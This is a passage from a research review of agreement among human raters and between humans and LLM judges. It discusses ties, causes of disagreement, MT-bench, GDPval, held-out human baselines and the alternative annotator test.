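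Ties can make agreement look worse than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas proposed by AI systems and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44.0 percent of the time (±14 points), but they picked opposite winners only 10.0 percent of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Some panels rate answers instead of choosing between them. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to create conversations and had models suggest the next line at each turn. Five people rated how similar each suggestion was to the writer's own line, on five levels for content and three for style, and said whether it was a reasonable way to continue. The dataset, UPHELD, covers around 30,000 suggestions. All five people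 agreed on about a quarter of items, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33. With only two possible verdicts, five people would be unanimous that often if about three in four people favoured the same one. Most of UPHELD's scales have more than two levels, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement even though they are close.

An LLM judge giving yes-or-no verdicts on UPHELD matched the most common human rating 93 percent of the time when all five people agreed, 80 percent when three or four did, and 76 percent when only two did. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because when only two of five people agree, another panel could easily have favored a different rating.

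For *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people a narrower question, whether a response broke a particular rule. The rules forbid things like flattering the user or claiming to have hobbies or a body. Six people labelled 90 responses, with two people on each, and agreed on 88.9 percent (kappa 0.76). In a second check on 180 responses, they agreed on 86.7 percent (kappa 0.73). Agreement on individual rules ranged from 75 to 95 percent, but each rule had only 20 responses, so that is the difference between agreeing on 15 and on 19.

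A rule that people apply consistently can still be hard for a model to apply. Two people agreed on whether a response was flattery 90 percent of the time, while the benchmark's main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 70 percent of the time.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. Ratings correlate strongly whenever the responses differ in quality much more than the raters differ over each response, so this figure is not comparable with an agreement rate of 97 percent. The same nine people could still split five to four over which of two responses of similar quality is better.

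| Study | Kind of judgement | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairwise, without ties | Summaries of Reddit posts | 72–73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Pairwise, from rankings | Answers to varied prompts | 73% screened, 77% unscreened |
| Bai and colleagues | Pairwise | Replies in conversation | 63%, researchers against crowdworkers |
| *HREF* | Pairwise | Answers to instructions | 67%, one person against the other three |
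| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Pairwise, without ties | Persuasive arguments | 56% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Pairwise, with ties | Research ideas | 44% |
| Subasic and colleagues | Ratings | Next lines in conversations | All five agree on about 25% |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes or no, against a rule | Chatbot responses | 87–89% |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Ratings | Model responses | Correlation of 0.967 |

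### Why people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in two large datasets by cause. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out each person's preference from the difference between their scores for the two answers. Raters disagreed about the better answer on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, raters had strong preferences in both directions.

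The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements about refusals were also common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2.

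One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and people split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues found that style or an underspecified prompt played a part in over 75 percent of disagreements, and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because most pairs of answers differ in length or formatting, including pairs on which everyone agrees. Without the same count for undisputed pairs, we can't tell how often those differences caused the disagreement. Identifying causes also takes judgement, and when three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

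**Underspecified prompts.** In another prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the model as a server, and the other showed a command prompt ready for input. Both are reasonable readings, so a rater who did not write the prompt has to guess which one the user meant.

The question that raters answer can also be too vague. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0 percent of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5 percent about which was safer, but only 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. An overall preference leaves each person to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can clarify the criteria and draw attention to details that someone missed, but it can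 also just lead people to go along with their colleagues.

People agree less often when the answers are nearly alike. The same researchers agreed about 80 percent of the time when one summary came from an early model and the other from a person, but only about 65 percent when both came from a single, more heavily trained model. In a pilot study by Subasic and colleagues, people could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the team dropped the comparison and kept the yes-or-no question.

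However, the pairs an LLM judge rates as close may not be the ones people find close. *STATe-of-Thoughts* grouped its pairs by how far apart the LLM judge had placed the two arguments in earlier comparisons. People agreed with one another 58 percent of the time on pairs with a small gap, 52 percent on those with a medium gap and 58 percent on those with a large one, so a large gap did not indicate that people would find the choice easier.

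Raters sometimes disagree because one notices an error that another misses. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward honest answers but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. Clicking on the addresses would have revealed the problem, so a rater who did might judge the same reply differently from one who didn't. Zhang and colleagues found errors behind 14 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, but they could only count errors they noticed themselves.

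**Carelessness.** Some raters don't pay attention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain the usual agreement figures by itself. Suppose that everyone who reads carefully chooses the same answer, and that careless raters flip a coin. About a third of all votes would have to be coin flips to bring agreement down to 72 percent, and about two-thirds to bring it down to 56 percent. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 292 of 310 participants passed both attention checks, and the 56 percent figure already excludes those who failed. Passing two checks doesn't prove that someone read every argument carefully, but it makes so much guessing unlikely.

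Removing labellers with poorer agreement doesn't necessarily improve the data. When Stiennon and colleagues did this, their reward model did not become more accurate, which suggests that those labellers' votes still contained useful information.

### Asking the same person twice

When each person votes only once on a pair of answers, researchers can't tell whether a split vote comes from noise or from lasting differences between people. If 80 percent of votes go to the new answer, two different people will agree 68 percent of the time, whether four in five people firmly prefer that answer or everyone wavers and picks it 80 percent of the time. Researchers have to ask the same people again to tell these cases apart. People with firm preferences will always repeat their choice, but people who waver will repeat it only 68 percent of the time.

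More generally, let q be the probability that a particular person picks the first answer on a particular occasion. If people decide afresh each time, the rate S at which they agree with themselves is

$$S = A + 2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

where A is human-human agreement, and Var(q) is the variance of q between people judging the same pair, averaged over all pairs. If people repeat their own choices no more often than they match a stranger's, the disagreement is all noise. The further S rises above A, the more of it comes from lasting differences.

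Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. Participants could choose "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer. The 68.0 percent figure is lower than the agreement between different people in several of the studies above, although the tasks were different. "Slightly better" votes were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" votes.

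This limits how well even a personalised judge could do. With S in place of A, the bounds on the agreement ceiling apply to a judge that knows each person's tastes perfectly. At 68 percent self-agreement, such a judge would match between 68 and 80 percent of their votes. The 68 percent figure is rough, because 75 comparisons leave a margin of about 11 points either way, and more if some of the ten people are much less consistent than others.

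People are more consistent in some judgments than in others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, not which was better. When people saw the same pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, their ratings were highly stable. Different people also gave fairly similar ratings, with overall scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale 78.1 percent of the time.

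People who vote on the same comparison more than once may remember their first choice and repeat it, which makes their preferences look firmer than they are. A consistent choice may also reflect a repeated mistake rather than taste, since someone who misses a false claim once may well miss it again.

Ouyang and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that some differences between labellers last. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the votes of four groups at a time. The models predicted preferences correctly 72.4 percent of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of the time for those in the remaining group. The drop of about three points suggests that the groups had slightly different preferences that persisted across prompts. The test provides little evidence about differences within a group, because the reward models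 were given only the prompt and the answer, not who had voted.

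## Studies that set a judge beside people on the same answers

The claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80 percent of the time comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which had GPT-4 and human raters judge the same answers. Researchers have since repeated the comparison with much newer judges, and several found agreement closer to two-thirds when the task was to predict which answer someone prefers.

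### The MT-bench study

The 80 MT-bench questions are split evenly into eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

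Each of the 58 raters judged at least 20 questions and voted after each turn, which produced about 3,000 votes. Some comparisons went to more than one rater, so Zheng and colleagues could measure how often people agreed with each other as well as with GPT-4.

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Two people, first turn | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
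| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Two people, second turn | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |

Dropping ties affects GPT-4 and people differently. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so a preference that would have changed with the order still counted. The 85 percent therefore excludes comparisons where GPT-4 contradicted itself, while the 81 percent includes those where a person would have contradicted themselves.

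A second set of about 3,000 votes came from visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena. Three judges evaluated the same conversations.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of votes left after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 agrees with people more often than the weaker judges do, by ten points or more when ties are included but by only three or four when they are excluded. The weaker judges gave far more ties and contradictory verdicts, and leaving those out hides most of their weakness. Zheng and colleagues also trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes. Its agreement was close to GPT-4's without ties, at 85.5 percent, but only 56.8 percent with them. An agreement figure that excludes ties should be reported with the share of comparisons it covers.

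### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

The 85 percent also averages over very different pairs of models. Zheng and colleagues excluded ties and plotted GPT-4's agreement with people for each pair against the gap between the two models' win rates. Agreement was about 70 percent for the most evenly matched models and nearly 100 percent for the most unequal.

There are two reasons to expect this, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributes. When one model is much better, its answers are often obviously better, so people agree with each other and a judge has an easier task. But a judge could also usually be right about these pairs by guessing the stronger model every time.

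On the most unequal pairs, almost 100 percent agreement may be only a few points better than always choosing the stronger model, so the evenly matched pairs are the better test. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70 percent of those, 20 points above guessing, so it was responding to something in the individual answers that people also responded to. A judge can reach 70 percent only if two people agree with each other at least 58 percent of the time, so people can't have been choosing at random either.

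Overall agreement depends on a study's mix of easy and close pairs, and this study had many easy ones. LLaMA-13B, whose win rate was 2 percent in coding and 15 percent in writing, appears in five of the 15 pairs. For two current models of similar quality, agreement should be closer to 70 percent than to 85.

### Why 85 against 81 does not make GPT-4 the better judge

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This is unremarkable. If two people agree 81 percent of the time, a judge can agree with them more often, up to 89 percent of the time, just by picking the majority's preferred answer more consistently than individual people do.

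Zheng and colleagues make the same point in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two people out of three. The abstract describes the two levels of agreement as the same, which is more cautious than the comparison of 85 with 81 might suggest.

The four-point gap is also small for the amount of data, with a margin of error of about four points even if every vote were independent. On the second turn the gap is three points, and when ties are included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them.

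The appendix also gives an upper limit for GPT-4, the rate at which a person agrees with the human majority, which was 90 percent without ties. This limit is too high, because the majority seems to include that person's own vote. When a comparison has two or three votes, including that vote puts the result exactly halfway between human-human agreement and 100 percent, whatever the true ceiling is. Human-human agreement without ties was 81 percent, and halfway from there to 100 is 90.5. The same rule reproduces the study's other three figures (81 percent with ties, and 91 and 83 percent on the second turn) to within a point, so the 90 percent adds no information beyond the human-human agreement rate.

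### When raters saw GPT-4's reasons

Whenever raters voted differently from GPT-4, they saw its written judgment and could call it reasonable and keep their vote, call it reasonable and change their vote, or call it wrong. They found it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent.

Some of these changes were probably corrections. In the example that Zheng and colleagues reproduce, the task was to write four headlines about bio-energy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4 pointed out that one set didn't mention ethics, which a hurried reader could easily miss. But in about 41 percent of cases, raters accepted the judgment as reasonable and still preferred the other answer, as we would expect if many of the disagreements were matters of taste.

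The 34 percent is weak evidence that GPT-4 had been right. Raters saw an argument for one side only, and two of the three buttons began with "Reasonable". No comparison group saw another person's argument or a deliberately bad one, so we don't know how persuasive any fluent explanation would have been. GPT-4's explanations could be fluent and wrong. In one printed in the paper, it adds 100, 90 and 90 and gets 295.

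The procedure could also move raters only towards GPT-4. If raters had changed their votes in 34 percent of the disagreements, agreement without ties would have risen from 85 to about 90 percent. But raters who already agreed with GPT-4 never saw a case for the other answer, and some of them might have switched if they had.

### Checks with newer judges

OpenAI ran a similar comparison for *GDPval*, its benchmark of professional work. Experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5 each compared a model's deliverable with one from a human professional in the same occupation. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7 percent of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. OpenAI describes the grader as within 5 percent of human agreement.

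The scoring makes the gap between the experts and the grader look smaller than it is. Identical verdicts count as full agreement, opposite winners as none, and a tie against a win as half, so a grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50 percent. The experts scored about 21 points above 50 percent and the grader about 16, or about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

Here too, the judge agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, unlike GPT-4 on MT-bench. The highest agreement a grader could reach is at least as high as the agreement between experts, so OpenAI's grader fell at least five percentage points short of it. The grader agreed with experts less when it graded the more capable OpenAI models. As on MT-bench, agreement was highest, both between grader and experts and among experts, for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from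 a professional's. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper proxy for expert grading but still recommends using experts.

Agreement was much higher in a study of dementia care. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk with simulated patients and compared its responses with those of other models. Six caregivers and four domain experts cast 1,200 votes on 400 pairs of responses, three per pair. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored each response separately, and the higher score won unless the two were within 0.05 of each other, which counted as a tie. The judge's verdict (win, loss or tie) matched the human majority on 81.3 percent of pairs, for a kappa of 0.64.

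People in the same study agreed with each other at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge's 0.64 isn't directly comparable, because the researchers scored it against a pooled label. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also reports a judge that matched the majority better than people matched each other, and warns that the comparison is not symmetric.

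The 81.3 percent agreement is also partly due to lopsided pairs. Every pair included the newly trained model, which people generally preferred. The kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 48 percent agreement, compared with 33 percent if the three verdicts had been equally common. Human agreement (kappa) was 0.78 when the opponent was a small untrained model and 0.43 when it was GPT-5.4.

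Still, few of the judge's errors were serious. On 51 of the 75 pairs where it departed from the majority, people called a tie and the judge narrowly preferred one answer. On the other 24, which were 6 percent of all pairs, the judge and the majority picked opposite winners. The tie threshold came from the human votes, which could have inflated the judge's agreement with them, but moving it between 0.03 and 0.08 changed kappa by less than 0.03.

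Agreement is lower when each label is one user's vote. For *DSArena* (2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues built a site where people submit their own data and choose between two complete analyses. On 500 of these choices, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2 percent of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2 percent. There were no ties, so guessing would give 50 percent agreement.

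Guessing is too low a bar here, because some models on the site were far stronger than others. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 433 of 551. Suppose a judge named Opus 5 whenever it appeared, otherwise named Sol whenever that appeared, and tossed a coin for everything else. Those win counts imply that it would have agreed with at least 63 percent of the site's 2,038 votes. The three LLM judges, which read the reports, did only a few points better on their sample. (The rule has the advantage of hindsight and of knowing the models' names, which the judges did not.)

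The newest test on ordinary chat is *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). Five current models judged the answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The votes covered 33 pairs of systems and excluded ties. The judges' median kappa with the human votes was 0.22. Because no human vote was a tie, every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. Kappa and the judge's tie rate are enough to estimate agreement without ties, assuming that voters chose the left and right answers about equally often.

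| Judge | Kappa | Judge's ties | Agreement without ties (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 15% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 18% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22% | 54% |

Part of the shortfall comes from the votes. Voters had a statistically clear favourite in 23 of the 33 pairs, and Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that favourite in 22 of them. The judges usually needed 25 verdicts to do so reliably, whereas eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. A judge can therefore disagree with three in ten individual votes and still identify the model that voters prefer.

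Noisy votes can't explain the differences between judges, though, because all five were scored against the same votes. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven of them. If Flash-Lite can match about 70 percent of the votes, then at least that level of agreement is possible, and the judges at 63 and 64 percent missed some votes that were predictable.

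Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the team that runs the Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English conversations from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. Either many of those voters chose almost at random, or the twelve models share preferences that many voters don't. The data can't show which, because each conversation has only one vote.

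Agreement is much higher when judges and people apply set criteria. Huang and colleagues' judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71) on the chatbot-behaviour rules in EUDAIMONIA, close to the 88.9 percent agreement between two people. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate students sorted answers using the same three categories and agreed on 90 to 93 percent of them.

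| Study | What the judge had to match | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | One vote, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Zheng and colleagues | One vote, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| *GDPval* | One expert's verdict, half credit for ties | 66% | 71% |
| Song and colleagues | Majority of three, with ties | 81% (kappa 0.64) | Kappa 0.52 |
| Sun and colleagues | One user's vote, no ties | 66–67% | – |
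| Han and Kim | One user's vote, without ties | 54–70% (estimated) | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes or no, against a rule | 87% | 89% |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Three factual categories | 90–93% | – |

The MT-bench figures are for the first turn.

### Have stronger judges raised agreement?

GPT-4 agreed with 87 percent of Arena votes in 2023, and the best judge in the 2026 test agreed with about 70 percent. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that judges have become worse, because the answers changed too. The 2023 votes covered models as weak as LLaMA-13B and Dolly-12B, while in ten of Han and Kim's 33 pairs neither system won as much as 60 percent of the votes. On the most evenly matched MT-bench models, GPT-4's agreement in 2023 was also about 70 percent.

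*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new judges fairly by giving all 54 models the same 1,994 answers. The models and three people each scored the answers against a reference answer. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.811 with the average human score, compared with 0.809 for the much newer GPT-5-chat. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, had the highest correlation, at 0.880. The differences are modest, and scoring against a reference answer is a narrower task than choosing between two answers, but more capable models did not consistently have higher correlations.

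In other tests, too, stronger models sometimes agreed less with people. In the drug-discovery study, which used 30 questions, GPT-5 had the lowest agreement with people on every component, below even Llama 3.1 70B. In Han and Kim's test, the two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did. The clearest gain from a stronger judge came early, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of it was due to fewer ties and contradictions.

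One explanation is that the judges are able enough but lack information about these particular people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, with ties as a third verdict. The best of eight large models, given no examples, matched only 48 percent of verdicts in one test and 50 percent in another. A majority vote of all eight did worse than Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained on human preferences. Qwen3-8B would have had little to learn from those preferences if people had simply been inconsistent.

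Better judges may also notice things that voters don't. Sun and colleagues found 37 comparisons in which all three judges thought one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68 to 78 percent of them, and the users chose it in 41 percent. In one, the user preferred a report with stronger charts, while two of the judges said the other handled incomplete survival data properly and did not mistake a non-significant result for proof that two groups were the same. The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, and 37 cases is a small sample. But if the judges were right, one with a weaker grasp of statistics might have agreed with the users more often.

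## Does a judge match a person, and which people?

Testing whether an LLM judge can stand in for a person requires giving both the same task. Many comparisons score the judge against a pooled label but score people against one another, which favours the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage on three software benchmarks and found that the best published judges agreed with the human panel less closely than its own members did. Whether a judge can stand in for a person also depends on who is on the panel.

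### Scoring people and judges against the same label

A panel's pooled rating is easier to match than a single person's rating. A held-out human baseline gives people the same easier target as the LLM judge by measuring how well each panel member agrees with the pooled ratings of the others.

He and colleagues calculated this baseline for three earlier studies, using the judge that performed best in each. GPT-4-turbo scored 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings. GPT-4 scored 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on changes to their code, and six volunteers rated how well each explained what changed and why. Mistral Large scored the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students also rated. The pooled label was the median rating, and the figures below are Krippendorff's alpha.

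| Criterion | Two people | One person and the rest of the panel | Judge and the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, adequacy of content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Code summaries, adequacy of content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last columns, and He and colleagues call the difference the raw gap. By that measure, the judge beats people on readability and on why the code changed. The matched gap compares the last two columns, and by that measure the judge is behind on every row, though its shortfalls on readability and on why the code changed are small enough to be chance. It was also behind on the conciseness and fluency of the summaries, by 0.11 to 0.30.

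The pairwise gap avoids pooling by treating the judge as one more rater. It compares the judge's average agreement with each person to the average agreement between two people. In all nine comparisons, people agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them, by 0.04 to 0.31, and only the readability gap could be due to chance. This test is easy for a judge to pass, because a consistent judge can agree with individuals more than they agree with each other.

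Some of the shortfall may come from how the judges use the scale. Alpha is lower for a judge that scores everything one point too low, even if it puts the items in the same order as people do. Such an offset matters less to someone who only wants a ranking.

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and all three were clearly below the held-out human baseline in all nine comparisons. Opus 4.8 agreed with the panel better than the original judge did in four of the nine, and the other two did so in two each. All three were better than GPT-4 at rating explanations of what changed (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41) but worse at rating explanations of why it changed (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75). The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models because they used the original studies' prompts, and those studies had picked their best judge from several candidates on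 the same items.

CodeVisionary, a newer system in which several agents score an item and then negotiate, beat the held-out person on one criterion, readability, by 0.52 to 0.40. The lead became statistically clear in a stricter check. On the fluency of Java summaries, however, CodeVisionary scored 0.02, compared with 0.52 for people.

### Sorting items by how much people agree

An overall agreement figure mixes easy items with disputed ones. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed grouping items by how strongly people agree and reporting each group separately. In one example, five people labelled each of about 10,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The judge's label was the most common of 20 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet.

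| People who chose the most common label | Share of items | People with each other (alpha) | Judge with the majority (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The judge seems to match people overall because it does better than they do on disputed items, which offsets doing worse on clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that disputed labels create much of the apparent match.

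They found the same pattern in MT-bench, though on few comparisons. They took three pairs of models and kept the comparisons with at least three human votes. Their figures imply that even when all the voters agreed, GPT-4 gave a different verdict on 11 of 51 comparisons, or about one in five, counting a tie as a verdict.

Elangovan and colleagues used a simulated judge that labels at random to show a problem with sorting items by whether people agree. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, any third label must match one of them. On those items, the two people agree with each other 0 percent of the time, but the random judge agrees with each of them 50 percent of the time.

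The same thing happens when an ordinary person replaces the judge. Suppose that on each prompt, 80 percent of people prefer the new answer. Three people vote on the prompts, and then a fourth person from the same population votes on them too.

| Panel's votes | Share of prompts | Two panel members agree | Newcomer agrees with a panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 52% | 100% | 79% |
| 2–1 | 48% | 33% | 56% |
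| All | 100% | 68% | 68% |

All the prompts are equally clear, and the newcomer is no different from anyone on the panel. The newcomer seems much better than the panel on disputed prompts and worse on clear ones because the panel's votes decide which prompts count as disputed. The panel's members must therefore disagree on the disputed prompts, but the newcomer's vote plays no part in the sorting.

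He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. On the 23 Java and 68 Python summaries whose content all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo was ahead of the held-out human baseline by 0.43 in both languages. In the control, one of the three human ratings served as the judge's, and a summary counted as disputed if the other two differed. This human "judge" was ahead by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo was ahead by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two ratings. Its apparent advantage on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than a person would.

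Most of GPT-4's advantage on commit messages came from pooling the human ratings. On the half of the messages where volunteers' scores for why the code changed differed by two points or more, GPT-4 agreed with the median at 0.63 and two people agreed with each other at 0.40, a lead of 0.24 before rounding. The lead fell to 0.06 against the held-out human baseline, and to 0.03 when three volunteers' ratings were used to sort the messages and the other three volunteers' ratings to measure agreement. Neither of these smaller leads is distinguishable from chance, though GPT-4 kept a small but statistically clear lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters.

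Sorting also exaggerates how well people do on clear items. When He and colleagues let five volunteers define the clear messages and tested the sixth, the sixth's agreement was 0.93 on what changed and 0.76 on why, rather than the 1.00 that is automatic when all six define them. GPT-4 still scored clearly below both figures, so its errors on clear messages are real.

For studies that need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives more weight to items on which people agree. For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings and D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's. Let R be the distance to expect from a scorer that ignores the item and draws ratings at random, in the proportions that people use. The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, and

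$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum w\,(R-D)}{\sum w\,(R-C)}$$

A judge that scores at random gets 0, and one that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other gets 1. A consistent judge can score above 1. Items count more when their raters agree, so ratings of 5, 5 and 5 give an item a large weight, while ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give it none. GPT-4 scored 0.87 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.76 on why the code changed.

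### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the held-out comparison into the alternative annotator test, which gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the person left out. The higher share wins, and if they are equal, both sides get a win.
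3. Count each side's wins as a percentage of items. Test whether the judge's percentage is higher than the person's minus a margin, ε.
4. Do the same for every other person, and adjust for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people vote A, A and B, and the judge picks A. When the third person is left out, the judge matches both remaining votes and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. The judge ties with each of the first two people, because they also voted A. If the judge picks B instead, it ties with all three. So with three people and two possible verdicts, a judge can only win or tie on a split item, and can only tie or lose on a unanimous one. For a judge as good as the panel, the wins and losses cancel out over the full set of items, which is why the test should not be run on disputed items alone.

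The margin ε accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. These margins are generous. At 0.2, a judge that outright beats a person on 10 percent of items and loses on 25 percent would pass against that person, given enough items. Passing therefore means that a judge is good enough for its price, not that it is as good as a person. The choice of margin can also decide the result. Of the four models they examined across different margins, nearly all failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3.

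Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-bench. GPT-4 had agreed with people on MT-bench slightly more often than they agreed with each other (85 against 81 percent, excluding ties), but the newer GPT-4o did not succeed against any of the three experts in the sample, even with a margin of 0.2. The sample had only 120 comparisons, with about two votes on each, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts.

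Most preference datasets can't meet the test's requirement that the same people label many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* avoids this requirement by drawing three human verdicts per item, replacing one at random with the judge's, and checking how much the group's alpha falls. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth, after allowing for sampling error. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each judge could use its best prompt. On MultiPref, the set of pairwise preferences, people's alpha was 0.28. Substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts raised it to 0.33, and substituting GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24. On a dataset about persuasion, every judge lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 or less.

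A pass means little when people barely agree with each other, because a judge can then hardly lower their agreement. In the simulations for *AltRA-Test*, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of its datasets of preferences between AI outputs are below that.

Trying many judges also makes it easier to find one that passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied Calderon and colleagues' test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. For 87 percent of the grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42 percent of all the combinations did. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some of the best ones may have passed by luck and would need checking on new answers.

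### When more than one verdict is right

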